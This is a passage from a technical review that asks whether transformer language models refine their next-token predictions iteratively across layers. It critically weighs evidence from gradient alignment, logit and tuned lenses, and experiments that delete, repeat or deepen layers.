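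A better control would pair each update with the gradient from a different passage. This shuffling preserves the averages and the outlier dimensions but breaks the link between an update and its own text. If the real pairs averaged −0.03 and the shuffled pairs −0.02, only a third of the effect would depend on the text. An untrained network would be a second control, since any alignment there must come from the architecture. Researchers have used untrained models this way to check claims about few-shot prompting. Belrose and colleagues reported neither control, so their experiment does not show how much of Pythia's alignment depends on the passage.

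### Falling loss in GPT-2 XL

In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) tested the same hypothesis without computing a gradient. They had GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model released by OpenAI in 2019, predict the last word of 330 English idioms from their beginnings. After each layer, they applied the final normalization and classifier to the hidden state of the last token and recorded the loss on the true ending.

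The median loss fell at almost every layer, both for idioms that the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. The mean loss also fell at nearly every layer, and for the correct answers it fell most in layers 20 to 38. By the convexity argument, updates that lower the early-exit loss should also have a negative dot product with the gradient of that loss. The result therefore agrees with Pythia's negative alignment, but it adds little evidence that the layers perform gradient descent.

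The most probable word changed less smoothly than the loss. For "every cloud has a silver", it was "fish" from layer 6 to layer 22 and "lining" from layer 23 onward. For "pie in the", it changed from "pudding" to "mouth", then to "pie", and finally to "sky" at layer 38. The model correctly completed "never" with "mind", but "mind" became the most probable word only after the last layer. The median loss can fall steadily even when individual answers change abruptly, so a steady fall does not show that every prediction develops through small corrections.

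Brothers and colleagues also tried to recognise wrong answers by measuring the loss on the word the model itself chose, which can be done without knowing the true ending. After the last layer this loss averaged 0.43 for correct answers and 1.91 for incorrect ones, equivalent to probabilities of about 65% and 15%. A correct answer had a lower loss than an incorrect one in 92% of pairs, and answers with a loss above 1.5 were very likely to be wrong.

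The paper connects this result to how quickly the hidden state converges on an output. But the 92% comes from the last layer alone, where the measure is the model's confidence in its answer, which can be read from the ordinary output without looking at any intermediate layer. The correct and incorrect groups separated more clearly when the true ending was the target, but this is partly true by definition, because an answer counts as incorrect when the true word does not end up with the highest probability.

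### Two gradients in one network

In their derivation, Belrose and colleagues apply the final classifier and then a loss function to each hidden state, and differentiate the result with respect to that state. This gives the gradient of the early-exit loss, which Jastrzębski and colleagues could use only in the last group of blocks in ResNet-110. Brothers and colleagues used the early-exit loss but no gradient.

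The choice between this gradient and the gradient of the final loss would matter little if later blocks hardly changed a gradient as it passed back through them. *ROCKET (2026)*, a paper on models that control robots, contains a bound on the change. Each block multiplies the gradient by the identity matrix plus a correction. If no correction is larger than $\varepsilon$, then the combined effect of $n$ blocks differs from the identity by at most

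$$e^{n\varepsilon} - 1$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, three blocks can change the gradient by at most 16% of its length. For twenty blocks the bound is 172%, which is too large to constrain the gradient's direction.

Patil and colleagues measured the change in six open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, among them Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They took the gradient at the last hidden state and carried it back unchanged to an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing. They used it to compute a gradient for that layer's weights and compared the result with the true gradient. In the last quarter of the layers, the average cosine similarity between the two ranged from 0.47 in Qwen3-8B to 0.59 in Llama-3.2-3B. It was low and noisy in most earlier layers.

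A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so later layers alter the gradient considerably even near the output. These figures are for weight gradients summed over a batch of 16 texts, and the agreement for single tokens could be better or worse. Another difference is that the early-exit gradient uses the error of the intermediate prediction, whereas Patil and colleagues used the error of the final prediction throughout. Pythia's negative alignment with the early-exit gradient is therefore weak evidence about its alignment with the gradient of the final loss, especially in early and middle layers.

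Training should produce different results for the two gradients. The attention layer and the small network in a transformer block each end in a matrix that training can enlarge or shrink. Suppose the updates from one of these components had a negative average dot product with the gradient of the final loss, taken just after the component. Enlarging its matrix slightly would then lower the training loss, so training would tend to enlarge it until the average reached zero. (A penalty on large weights would leave the average slightly below zero.) At the end of training, a component can therefore be essential to the prediction and still show almost no average alignment with this gradient. The early-exit gradient leaves out the later layers, so this balance does not apply to it except at the end of the network, where the two gradients are the same. Reporting both measurements, and whether the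 gradients were taken before or after each update, would be more informative than reporting either measurement alone.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared block updates with activation gradients in newer language models, although several recent papers come close to doing so. The Pythia result remains the main direct measurement.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) made the closest measurement in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On ten mathematics problems, they measured the cosine between each update and the direction from the current hidden state to the final one. It was positive, which they interpreted as movement toward the final representation. But the path to the final state is the sum of all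 the remaining updates, including the one being measured. If 16 updates of equal length remain and all are perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of 0.25 with their sum, and for the last update the cosine is always 1. Positive values would therefore be expected even if the layers did unrelated things.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the early-exit loss was lower in late layers, while early layers were poor at predicting tokens directly. They measured the loss against the text that LLaDA eventually produced, so the falling loss shows convergence on the model's final output, which may be wrong.

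Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, used a stricter comparison, similar to shuffled pairs. In six language models, they compared each intermediate hidden state with its own final state and with final states from other contexts. Early in the network, a hidden state became closer to its own final state than to the average alternative, but many individual alternatives were even closer. The number of these closer alternatives generally fell with depth. A hidden state's direction could align better with that of its final state while the distance between the two barely changed, so whether the layers appear to converge depends partly on the measure.

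*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) compared updates with the current hidden state, as the 2025 work on depth efficiency had done, but also varied the difficulty of the task. In almost all the Pythia models it tested, updates resembled the hidden state less when a problem required more steps of reasoning. The layers apparently added more new material for harder problems. This could be part of improving an estimate or of a longer calculation, and comparing updates with the hidden state alone cannot distinguish the two.

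Pythia's result also might not carry over unchanged to other models. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs (2026)* compared intermediate layers with the final one in older and newer models. In Llama2-7B, released in 2023, the similarity rose early and smoothly. In Llama-3-8B and several Qwen models, it stayed low for most of the network and rose sharply only near the end. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was an exception among the newer models, with similar logits across its layers. When intermediate states differ this much from the final one, the final classifier may decode them incorrectly. The gradient of the early-exit loss would then describe how to improve a prediction that the network never uses.

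## Reading predictions out of intermediate layers

The experiments on Pythia and GPT-2 XL measured early-exit loss by applying the model's final classifier to hidden states from intermediate layers, which the classifier never received in training. If the classifier decodes these states poorly, the loss is less meaningful. Much of the case for iterative inference in language models depends on predictions decoded this way.

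### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced this kind of decoding for language models in 2020 and named it the logit lens. A language model computes its logits by normalizing the last hidden state and multiplying it by the output matrix $W_U$. The last hidden state is the sum of any intermediate state and all the later updates, so

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\Big)$$

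The logit lens drops the sum:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In GPT-2, the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily toward the final answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, illustrates the typical pattern with a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer.

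The logit lens needs no training and is the same at every layer. It treats all layers as if they shared one coordinate system. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that this works near the output but often fails earlier. In some models it fails almost everywhere. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and that including the last transformer layer in the decoder helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the decoded predictions of GPT-Neo-2.7B made no sense before layer 21. In the open models BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the current input token, which is rarely a plausible continuation.

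The logit lens is also biased. The gap of 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo-2.7B, mentioned in the previous section, is the KL divergence between the final average prediction $p$ and the decoded average $q_l$ at layer $l$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ and is zero only if the two averages agree. This gap is too large for the decoded predictions to count as beliefs that the model updates as evidence comes in. A rational forecaster's probabilities do not drift in a direction known in advance, because anyone who knew the direction could profit by betting against them. The decoded predictions also fail Greff and colleagues' condition that early estimates should not be off in a consistent direction. But the decoding itself may cause the bias. If later layers add roughly the same vector to every hidden state, the model can rely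 on that vector, and a lens that leaves it out will give distorted predictions.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens in two steps. They first added a learned constant $b_l$ to stand in for the average of the missing updates. For example, suppose a model chooses between "the" and "cat", and the logit lens gives them scores of 2 and 0 at some layer. If the later layers always subtract 2 from the first score, the logit lens assigns "the" a probability of 88%, while the final prediction is 50%. A constant is enough to fix this. The second correction is a learned matrix $A_l$, which handles information that the layer stores along different directions from those the output matrix reads. The result is the tuned lens:

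$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Each layer has its own affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by an added constant. Training starts from the logit lens, with $A_l$ set to the identity and $b_l$ to zero, then adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the decoded one. The target is the model's output, not the actual next token, so the lens cannot lower its training loss by learning facts about the text that the model does not use. A full set of lenses takes less than an hour to train on one eight-GPU machine.

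In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens, with much less bias, and its predictions improved from layer to layer. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found a similar gain from learning a map for each layer, which raised the accuracy of decoding the middle layers from 5–8% with the output matrix alone to 30–36%. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026), Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues trained 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in the 2023 study.

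The tuned lens's low bias comes partly from how it is trained. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to a token's logit is $q - p$, the decoded probability minus the final one. If $b_l$ could shift each token's logit independently, training would stop only when each token's average decoded probability equaled its average final probability. But $b_l$ has far fewer parameters than the vocabulary has tokens, so the match is approximate. A small bias in the tuned lens is therefore weak evidence that the network itself maintains an unbiased estimate.

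A trained lens could also pick up information that the model never uses. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal changed the decoded prediction most. They then removed the same directions from the hidden state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and let the model finish its computation. Directions with more influence on the decoded prediction also tended to have more influence on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89), and none influenced the decoded prediction alone. In a second test, on Pythia 160M, they swapped in values from unrelated text along the ten most influential directions. The change in the decoded prediction resembled the change in the model's output less closely in earlier layers than in later ones, so readings from early layers are less reliable.

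### Improvement with depth is not enough

In the discussion of *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a commenter cited the two lenses as evidence that GPT models update a prediction iteratively. The author disagreed, saying that separately trained decoders should do better in later layers even if the network only composes features. The author argued that demonstrating iterative prediction would require a single lens that works at every layer, because only that would show that the layers update one consistent representation.

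The objection is sound, and the way Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens strengthens it. At the last layer, the lens can reproduce the model's output exactly by leaving the hidden state unchanged. One layer earlier, a single affine map has to approximate the effect of one transformer layer, and near the input it has to approximate the whole network. The decoded prediction must therefore converge on the final one whatever the layers do, though it may not improve at every step.

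Affine maps are also flexible. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which one affine map joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, independently trained one with little loss of performance. Using a different map for each layer can make quite different formats look like successive versions of the same prediction.

The logit lens uses one lens for all layers, so its success on GPT-2 is better evidence for a shared format than the tuned lens's success on many models. Its failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT are evidence against a format that matches the output in all layers, but they do not rule out some other constant format. Training a single affine map on hidden states from all layers together would test for one. Belrose and colleagues did something close to this when they applied each layer's tuned lens to every other layer.

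### Transfer between layers

They carried out this test on Pythia 12B. If $\mathcal{L}_l(h_m)$ is the average loss when the lens from layer $l$ decodes hidden states from layer $m$, the transfer penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_l(h_m) - \mathcal{L}_l(h_l)$$

Penalties were low overall and tended to grow with the distance between layers. The forum critic called these penalties small but meaningfully different from zero, and considered them suggestive but not compelling evidence of iterative prediction.

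The sign of the penalty also indicates whether the change of format between layers outweighs the improvement in the estimate. Suppose the lens for layer 10 has a loss of 3.0 on its own layer and the lens for layer 11 has a loss of 2.9. If layer 11 had improved the estimate without changing its format, the layer-10 lens would also have a loss of about 2.9 on layer 11, and the penalty would be −0.1. Belrose and colleagues reported that moving a lens to a nearby layer usually caused a modest increase in loss. So even between neighbouring layers, the change of format seems to have raised the old lens's loss more than the better estimate lowered it.

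A gradual drift would explain this pattern. If the direction encoding some part of the prediction turned by 5 degrees at each layer, a lens fitted to one layer would pick up 99.6% of the signal one layer later, 87% six layers later, and none eighteen layers later. Each layer could still build on the previous layer's estimate, even though no single lens would work for all layers.

Belrose and colleagues found independent evidence of drift in the covariances of the hidden states, which describe how the entries of a hidden state vary together across tokens. The covariances grew less alike as the distance between layers increased, and those of the final layer often differed sharply from the rest. Pairs of layers with more similar covariances had lower transfer penalties, with a rank correlation of −0.78. But both similarity and penalty change with the distance between layers, so the correlation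 does not show that the drift in covariance causes the penalties. Part of the effect comes from two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4. Lenses trained on layers with these dimensions transferred worse to layers without them than the other way round. Belrose and colleagues still found the gradual drift after removing the outliers.

Low transfer penalties between neighbouring layers are only limited evidence for refinement. The forum commenter suggested that residual connections might explain them, because most of the hidden state passes through a layer unchanged. If a layer computed a feature unrelated to the prediction and wrote it along directions that the lens ignores, the earlier layer's lens would work exactly as before. The transfer results are therefore consistent both with layers that refine an estimate in a slowly changing format and with layers that build new features alongside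 an earlier prediction. They are hard to reconcile with a format that stays constant from the first layer to the last.

It is difficult to judge from the learned maps how much the format changes. Pettyjohn and colleagues restricted the correction in each lens for GPT-2 Small to 64 of 768 directions. Averaged over all layers, the KL divergence from the final prediction was 0.60, versus 0.54 with unrestricted maps. So a change along relatively few directions seems to account for most of the difference between intermediate states and states the output matrix can decode, at least in a model on which the logit lens already worked fairly well. The first layers were the hardest to decode with either kind of map.

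### Frequent tokens first

If layers refine a prediction, we should be able to describe how it changes. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. They sorted the vocabulary by token frequency and recorded the most probable token at each layer.

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens, which include words like "the", made up more than 75% of the first layer's top predictions but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of the first-layer predictions from this group and close to 100% of those outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Across the four models, later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of the early top predictions. Gupta and colleagues call this process "guess-then-refine". In their account,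 the early layers have little context available and predict from word frequencies, and later layers substitute words that suit the passage.

The result depends on the lens, since rare tokens dominate the early layers under the logit lens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early states, which is plausible given its record elsewhere. But a tuned lens can also produce frequent tokens on its own. If a hidden state contained nothing that an affine map could use, the lens's best output would be the model's average prediction, supplied by the constant $b_l$, and its top token would always be a very common one.

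To test for a bias toward frequent tokens, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of "the" on the training loss reduced a thousandfold. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, so the result is unlikely to come from common words receiving more training updates. They also noted that lenses for later layers, trained in the same way, do not favour frequent tokens. This is less persuasive, because later hidden states contain more information, so a lens needs to rely less on overall token frequencies there. A lens trained on a constant input would give a useful baseline for measuring how much the early predictions depend on the hidden state.

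### Replacement and refinement

Replacing four predictions out of five is compatible with steady refinement if the estimate being refined is a whole probability distribution. Suppose an early layer gives "the" a probability of 20% and spreads the remaining 80% over thousands of other tokens. If those probabilities are accurate and the final layer puts nearly all its probability on one token, "the" will remain the top choice in one case out of five. In the other four, the layers will have replaced it without correcting a mistake. A high replacement rate is equally compatible with a network that first gathers context and then retrieves an answer, with no early estimate to improve.

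Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not rely on a lens. They gave Pythia-6.9B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with the answers A to D, and at one layer replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the state in an early layer, but answered with a sentiment word when they replaced it after a transition partway through the network. The tuned lens ranked the valid options at the top from about the same depth, though the two methods disagreed for Llama3-8B. The early layers apparently narrow the answer to the permitted options, and the later ones choose among them. This is refinement in the sense that the set of candidates shrinks, but the two parts of the network do recognisably different things.

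The depth at which a prediction settles also depends on the word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the ranking around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, saw the same contrast in GPT-OSS-120B, a model trained to reason at length. Words such as "and" and "is" settled in shallow layers, while the results of calculations and final answers settled only in deep ones. They applied the output matrix directly to the intermediate states, so late settling could partly be late conversion into the output format, though that would not easily explain why different kinds of words in the same text settle at such different depths.

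Layers can keep adding to a hidden state after the top prediction read from it has stopped changing. Early settling is therefore compatible with the finding of Liu and colleagues that almost no tokens in Pythia-410m finish early, because they measured the size of the updates. Some of the later updates may adjust the probabilities of other candidates or help predict later tokens.

Refinement does not always make predictions more accurate. Belrose and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which the solved examples in a prompt had wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, predictions decoded from an early layer were more accurate than the final ones, which had fallen to chance. The later layers were still converging on the model's output, but that output followed the misleading examples.

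### Three phases

Gupta and colleagues divided the process into guessing and refining. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni looked for divisions in the format of the hidden states in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (May 2026). They trained tuned lenses for eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the directions in the hidden state on which the lens's correction acted most strongly and measured how much these overlapped with the next layer's directions. The overlap rose over the first layers, stayed high through most of the network and fell toward the end.

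| Phase | Average share of the layers | Final token ranked first by the logit lens | Final token ranked first by the trained lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | about 1% | rises to about 35% |
| Middle | 59% | 3% to 10% | rises to about 56% |
| Last | 21% | 30% to 50% | rises further |

In this interpretation, the first phase introduces a set of candidate tokens, the middle phase raises one above the others, and the last phase writes that token in a form the output matrix can decode. Deeper models mainly have a longer middle phase, which grew by 0.89 layers for each additional layer in the Qwen2.5 models and by 0.62 in the OLMo2 models.

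The middle phase is the best candidate for iterative inference, because the prediction improves while the directions the lens relies on change slowly. But the logit lens recovers almost nothing there, so the prediction is not yet in the output format. This also affects measurements of gradient alignment, because in models like these the early-exit loss becomes informative only in roughly the last fifth of the network.

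The three phases are partly a product of the method. Lombardo and colleagues searched for exactly two boundaries, one in each half of the network, after showing that a curve with a single broad hump fitted the overlap well. The fall in overlap at the end may also have a technical cause, because the lens needs almost no correction near the output, and the strongest directions of a correction close to zero are poorly determined. Even in a layer that needs a substantial correction, the directions may not be unique. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that a restricted lens could predict nearly as well as an unrestricted one with a different solution. Better evidence for a separate last phase is that the updates there became up to ten times longer and the logit lens began to work. Lombardo and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and they say their account of what each phase does rests on correlations.

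### Content that is not a draft of the next word

A trained lens has a further limitation that matters for the choice between refinement and composition. Because its target is the final prediction, it can skip over whatever the layer currently represents and go straight to the likely outcome. Pettyjohn and colleagues attribute this observation to the developers of the Jacobian lens, which does not use the final prediction as a target. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, describes the method. It measures how a small change in the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$ affects the last hidden state at that position and all later ones, and averages the result over a thousand prompts:

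$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Applying the logit lens to $J_l h_l$ then gives the words that such a hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

In one example, Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 was prompted to count to five and introspect deeply, but it only counted. In its middle layers, the lens decoded words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The decoded words switched to the next token only in the last few layers. Including later positions favours words that the model might use at some other time, but the paper reports qualitatively similar results for a version restricted to the current position.

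These words look more like intermediate results, as composition predicts, than early drafts of the next number. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports a comparable case in which a model had to supply "worst" as the opposite of "best". Its middle layers determined that the answer should be a superlative and an antonym, and "worst" ranked first only in the final layers. The tuned lens shows that the middle layers often contain information about the next token too, so the same hidden state can hold both a provisional prediction and the intermediate results that later layers use to change it.

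## Removing, repeating and adding layers in language models

A lens reads hidden states without changing them, but researchers can also delete a layer, run one twice, or compare models of different depths. Refinement, composition and averaging imply different results. If layers refine an estimate, deleting one leaves a slightly worse estimate, which later layers can partly repair, and running one twice should help until the estimate settles. If each layer builds on the features of the one before, either change should do serious damage. If the network averages the contributions of many layers, it should also survive a deletion, since it loses only one contribution. But the remaining layers should not compensate for the loss, and running a layer twice should not help, because it only counts the same contribution twice.

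### Deleting a layer

Belrose and colleagues deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on held-out text. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any one of the others barely raised the loss, much as Veit and colleagues had found in image classifiers.

This is strong evidence against composition in which every layer depends on the one before. It is weaker evidence about rare computations, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. If deleting a layer raises the loss by 1 on only one token in a hundred, the average rises by only 0.01. The effect of removing layers also depends on the task. Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, cite earlier work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but clearly damaged its performance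 in mathematics.

They therefore tested Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems and looked for the largest effect of a deletion instead of the average one. They skipped one layer, let the rest of the network run, and compared each later layer's update with the update it had made in the intact network:

$$\frac{\lVert F_l(\bar h_l) - F_l(h_l)\rVert}{\lVert F_l(h_l)\rVert}$$

Here $\bar h_l$ is the hidden state that reaches layer $l$ after the deletion. The value recorded for each pair of layers is the maximum over all tokens and problems.

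Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed those updates much less, although it affected the output about as strongly. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the predictions for later tokens barely changed. They concluded that the first half gathers information and builds on it, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

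If layers refine a shared estimate by correcting one another's errors, removing one should change the later layers' updates. The size of the change depends on the step size. Suppose gradient descent moves a number $h$ toward 0 by subtracting $\eta h$ at each step. Skipping one step makes every later update larger by a factor of $1/(1-\eta)$, so later updates double with $\eta = 0.5$ and grow by about 5% with $\eta = 0.05$. The weak response to removing a layer in the second half of Llama is therefore evidence against large corrective steps on a shared estimate, but it is compatible with small corrective steps or with layers that contribute independently.

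The pattern was similar in most of the other Llama and Qwen models, and instruction tuning did not change it. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers barely used one another's results from previous tokens. The model combined information from across the text only from about layer 40 onward, much of it through a single layer. Deleting that layer would presumably do far more harm than deleting one of its neighbours, so some models may be less robust to losing a layer than Pythia.

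### Deeper models

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new kinds of computation, or it could spread the same computation over more layers. To find out which, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to each layer of one with 14 billion. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The larger model therefore seems to spread the same computation over more layers, though this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

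Liu and colleagues asked how such stretching affects the loss. They compared composition and averaging with a third possibility, which they call procedural assembly, in which the layers move the hidden state along a smooth path in small steps, much as a computer simulates a planet's orbit. Gradient descent with very small steps on a smooth loss is one example.

Their first measurement was the angle between successive hidden states,

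$$\theta(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \arccos\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}$$

for about two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410m the first and last layers turned the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, and the layers between them turned it by much less. Treating the 24 angles for each token as a vector, Liu and colleagues found two clusters. The larger one, with 99.6% of the tokens, lay close to an idealised path that turns by 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees, at every middle layer. Tokens in the other cluster stopped turning early. That is probably not a sign of composition, since the ones that Liu and colleagues checked were simply the first tokens of their documents.

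The average turn per middle layer was smaller in deeper Pythia models, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Under composition, a deeper model would instead keep the early layers of a shallow one and add new stages after them. Qwen 2.5 and OPT models gave similar results, although the last few layers in OPT seemed to form a separate stage.

Layers may turn the hidden state by equal amounts without doing equal amounts of work. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Jun-Sik Yoo approximated each layer with simple maps that used only a token's own hidden state. These maps reproduced the direction of the update almost perfectly. When Yoo substituted them for the real layer, the model's output tended to change more where the approximation was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Pythia-410m. Much of the turning may therefore re-express what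 the hidden state already contains, while the small part that the maps miss may do more to determine the prediction.

Small turns are consistent with both averaging and a smooth path. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates is evidence against a smooth path, but Liu and colleagues did not consider it decisive because they had no reference for how large the angle between updates would be in a network known to follow such a path.

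### How the loss falls with depth

The rate at which the loss falls as models get deeper offers a second test. Liu and colleagues described the loss of a language model as

$$L = L_0 + c_m\,m^{-\alpha_m} + c_\ell\,\ell^{-\alpha_\ell} + c_D\,D^{-\alpha_D}$$

where $m$ is the length of the hidden state, $\ell$ the number of layers, $D$ the number of training tokens and $L_0$ the loss that no model can avoid. Their estimate of 1.2 ± 0.3 for the depth exponent $\alpha_\ell$ comes from fitting this formula to 203 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022, after setting aside the 40 with the highest losses. Leaving the unusual first and last layers out of the count changed it to 1.1 ± 0.2.

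Averaging and a smooth path predict different exponents. The loss grows with the square of the error in the final hidden state, so the question is how that error depends on depth. Under averaging, each of $\ell$ layers contributes an error of order $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, and their sum grows only as the square root of their number, which gives

$$\sqrt{\ell}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell} = \ell^{-1/2}, \qquad L \propto \ell^{-1}$$

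On a smooth path, each layer replaces a short piece of curve with a straight segment. The segment has a length of order $1/\ell$ and misses the curve by an amount of order $1/\ell^2$, so

$$\sqrt{\ell}\cdot\frac{1}{\ell^2} = \ell^{-3/2}, \qquad L \propto \ell^{-3}$$

Doubling the depth would halve this part of the loss under averaging and cut it to an eighth on a smooth path. (If the errors on the smooth path all pointed the same way, the exponent would be 2.)

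To check the predictions, Liu and colleagues built small "teacher" networks with 128 layers and trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce their outputs. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, its hidden state followed a smooth path, and the students' exponent rose from about 1 to about 3 during training. When the teacher's layers had independent random weights, its hidden state moved like a random walk, and the exponent stayed close to 1. The students of these random teachers also resembled language models in their even turns and nearly perpendicular neighbouring updates. When Liu and colleagues gave the students blocks that follow a curve more accurately, the exponent rose to about 4 for the smooth teachers and remained near 1 for the random ones.

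The exponent near 1 in language models therefore favours averaging, but incomplete training could also explain it. Students of smooth teachers also had exponents near 1 when they had not finished training, and training was especially slow when the teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs. Language models are often trained on such targets, since many contexts nearly determine the next token. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they were interested in the effect of depth after training converges, but the Chinchilla models may not have converged in the relevant sense.

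The angles are also less decisive than they seem, because even the students that learned a smooth path had large angles between neighbouring updates, though smaller than those of the other students. Depth and width rise together in the Chinchilla family, which makes it hard to separate their effects in the fit. When Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, the exponent averaged 1.01 with a spread of only 0.02. That spread would rule out their original estimate of 1.2, so the wider error bars are safer.

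They also allow for a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. To illustrate this, they gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the tokens naming the landmark, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring a state at the landmark's tokens worked at many layers in an earlier group, and restoring the one at "downtown" worked at many layers in a later group. The illustration uses only one sentence, and the five smaller models they tried gave "Seattle" too little probability for the test to work.

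### Which kinds of gradient descent remain possible

These measurements count against the simplest version of the loss-descent account, in which every layer takes a small step in almost the same downhill direction. But the steps of gradient descent need not point in similar directions. In a standard method called exact line search, each step continues until the loss stops falling in that direction, which makes every step perpendicular to the one before.

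Noisy gradient descent can even be identical to averaging. Suppose layer $t$ obtains a noisy guess $x_t$ of the right answer and updates the running estimate by

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}(x_t - h_{t-1})$$

This is a gradient step of size $1/t$ on the squared error $\tfrac12(h - x_t)^2$. With guesses of 10, 14 and 12, the estimate goes from 10 to 12 and stays at 12, which is the average of all three. In general $h_t$ is the mean of the first $t$ guesses, and if their errors are independent, its expected squared error falls as $1/t$. A network that worked this way would have the exponent that Liu and colleagues found.

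The term $-h_{t-1}$ makes each update in this network depend on the current estimate, unlike in a network that simply adds up votes. The skipping experiment should detect this dependence only faintly, because removing layer 40 of such a network changes the update at layer 41 by about one part in forty. The weak effects of skipping in Llama's second half therefore do not rule out this kind of network.

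These results count less against the implicit-learner account. Liu and colleagues used ordinary web text and averaged over most of the network. A few layers that fit a small model to examples only when a prompt contains them would hardly affect their figures.

### Running layers again without retraining

Repeating a layer tests whether its operation is a reusable step, which deleting it cannot show. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran selected layers of pretrained models several times without changing any weights. With Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, they tried every range of consecutive layers, running each three times. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to, fell for every range, in some cases almost to chance.

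If the middle layers applied one general-purpose refinement step, at least some of these loops should have helped. Their failure is weaker evidence against a version of refinement in which the hidden state's format changes across layers, because the second pass gives the loop's first layer a hidden state in a later format than it normally receives. Lys and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to hidden states unlike those the layers received in training.

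To keep the hidden state closer to its usual range, they averaged the results of the passes with the original state:

$$\hat h^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}$$

$h^{(0)}$ is the state after the normal single pass and $h^{(i)}$ is the state after $i$ extra passes. The best range for Gemma 2 2B was now layers 10 to 13. With that range, accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 68.75% to 69.53%, but Lys and colleagues had picked the range for its score on that test. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 25.0% to 26.0%, and accuracy on easy science questions fell from 80.3% to 80.0%. The best ranges in the other models were also around the middle. Gemma 2 9B gained at most about a third of a point on any test, and Llama 3 8B gained on some tests and lost on others.

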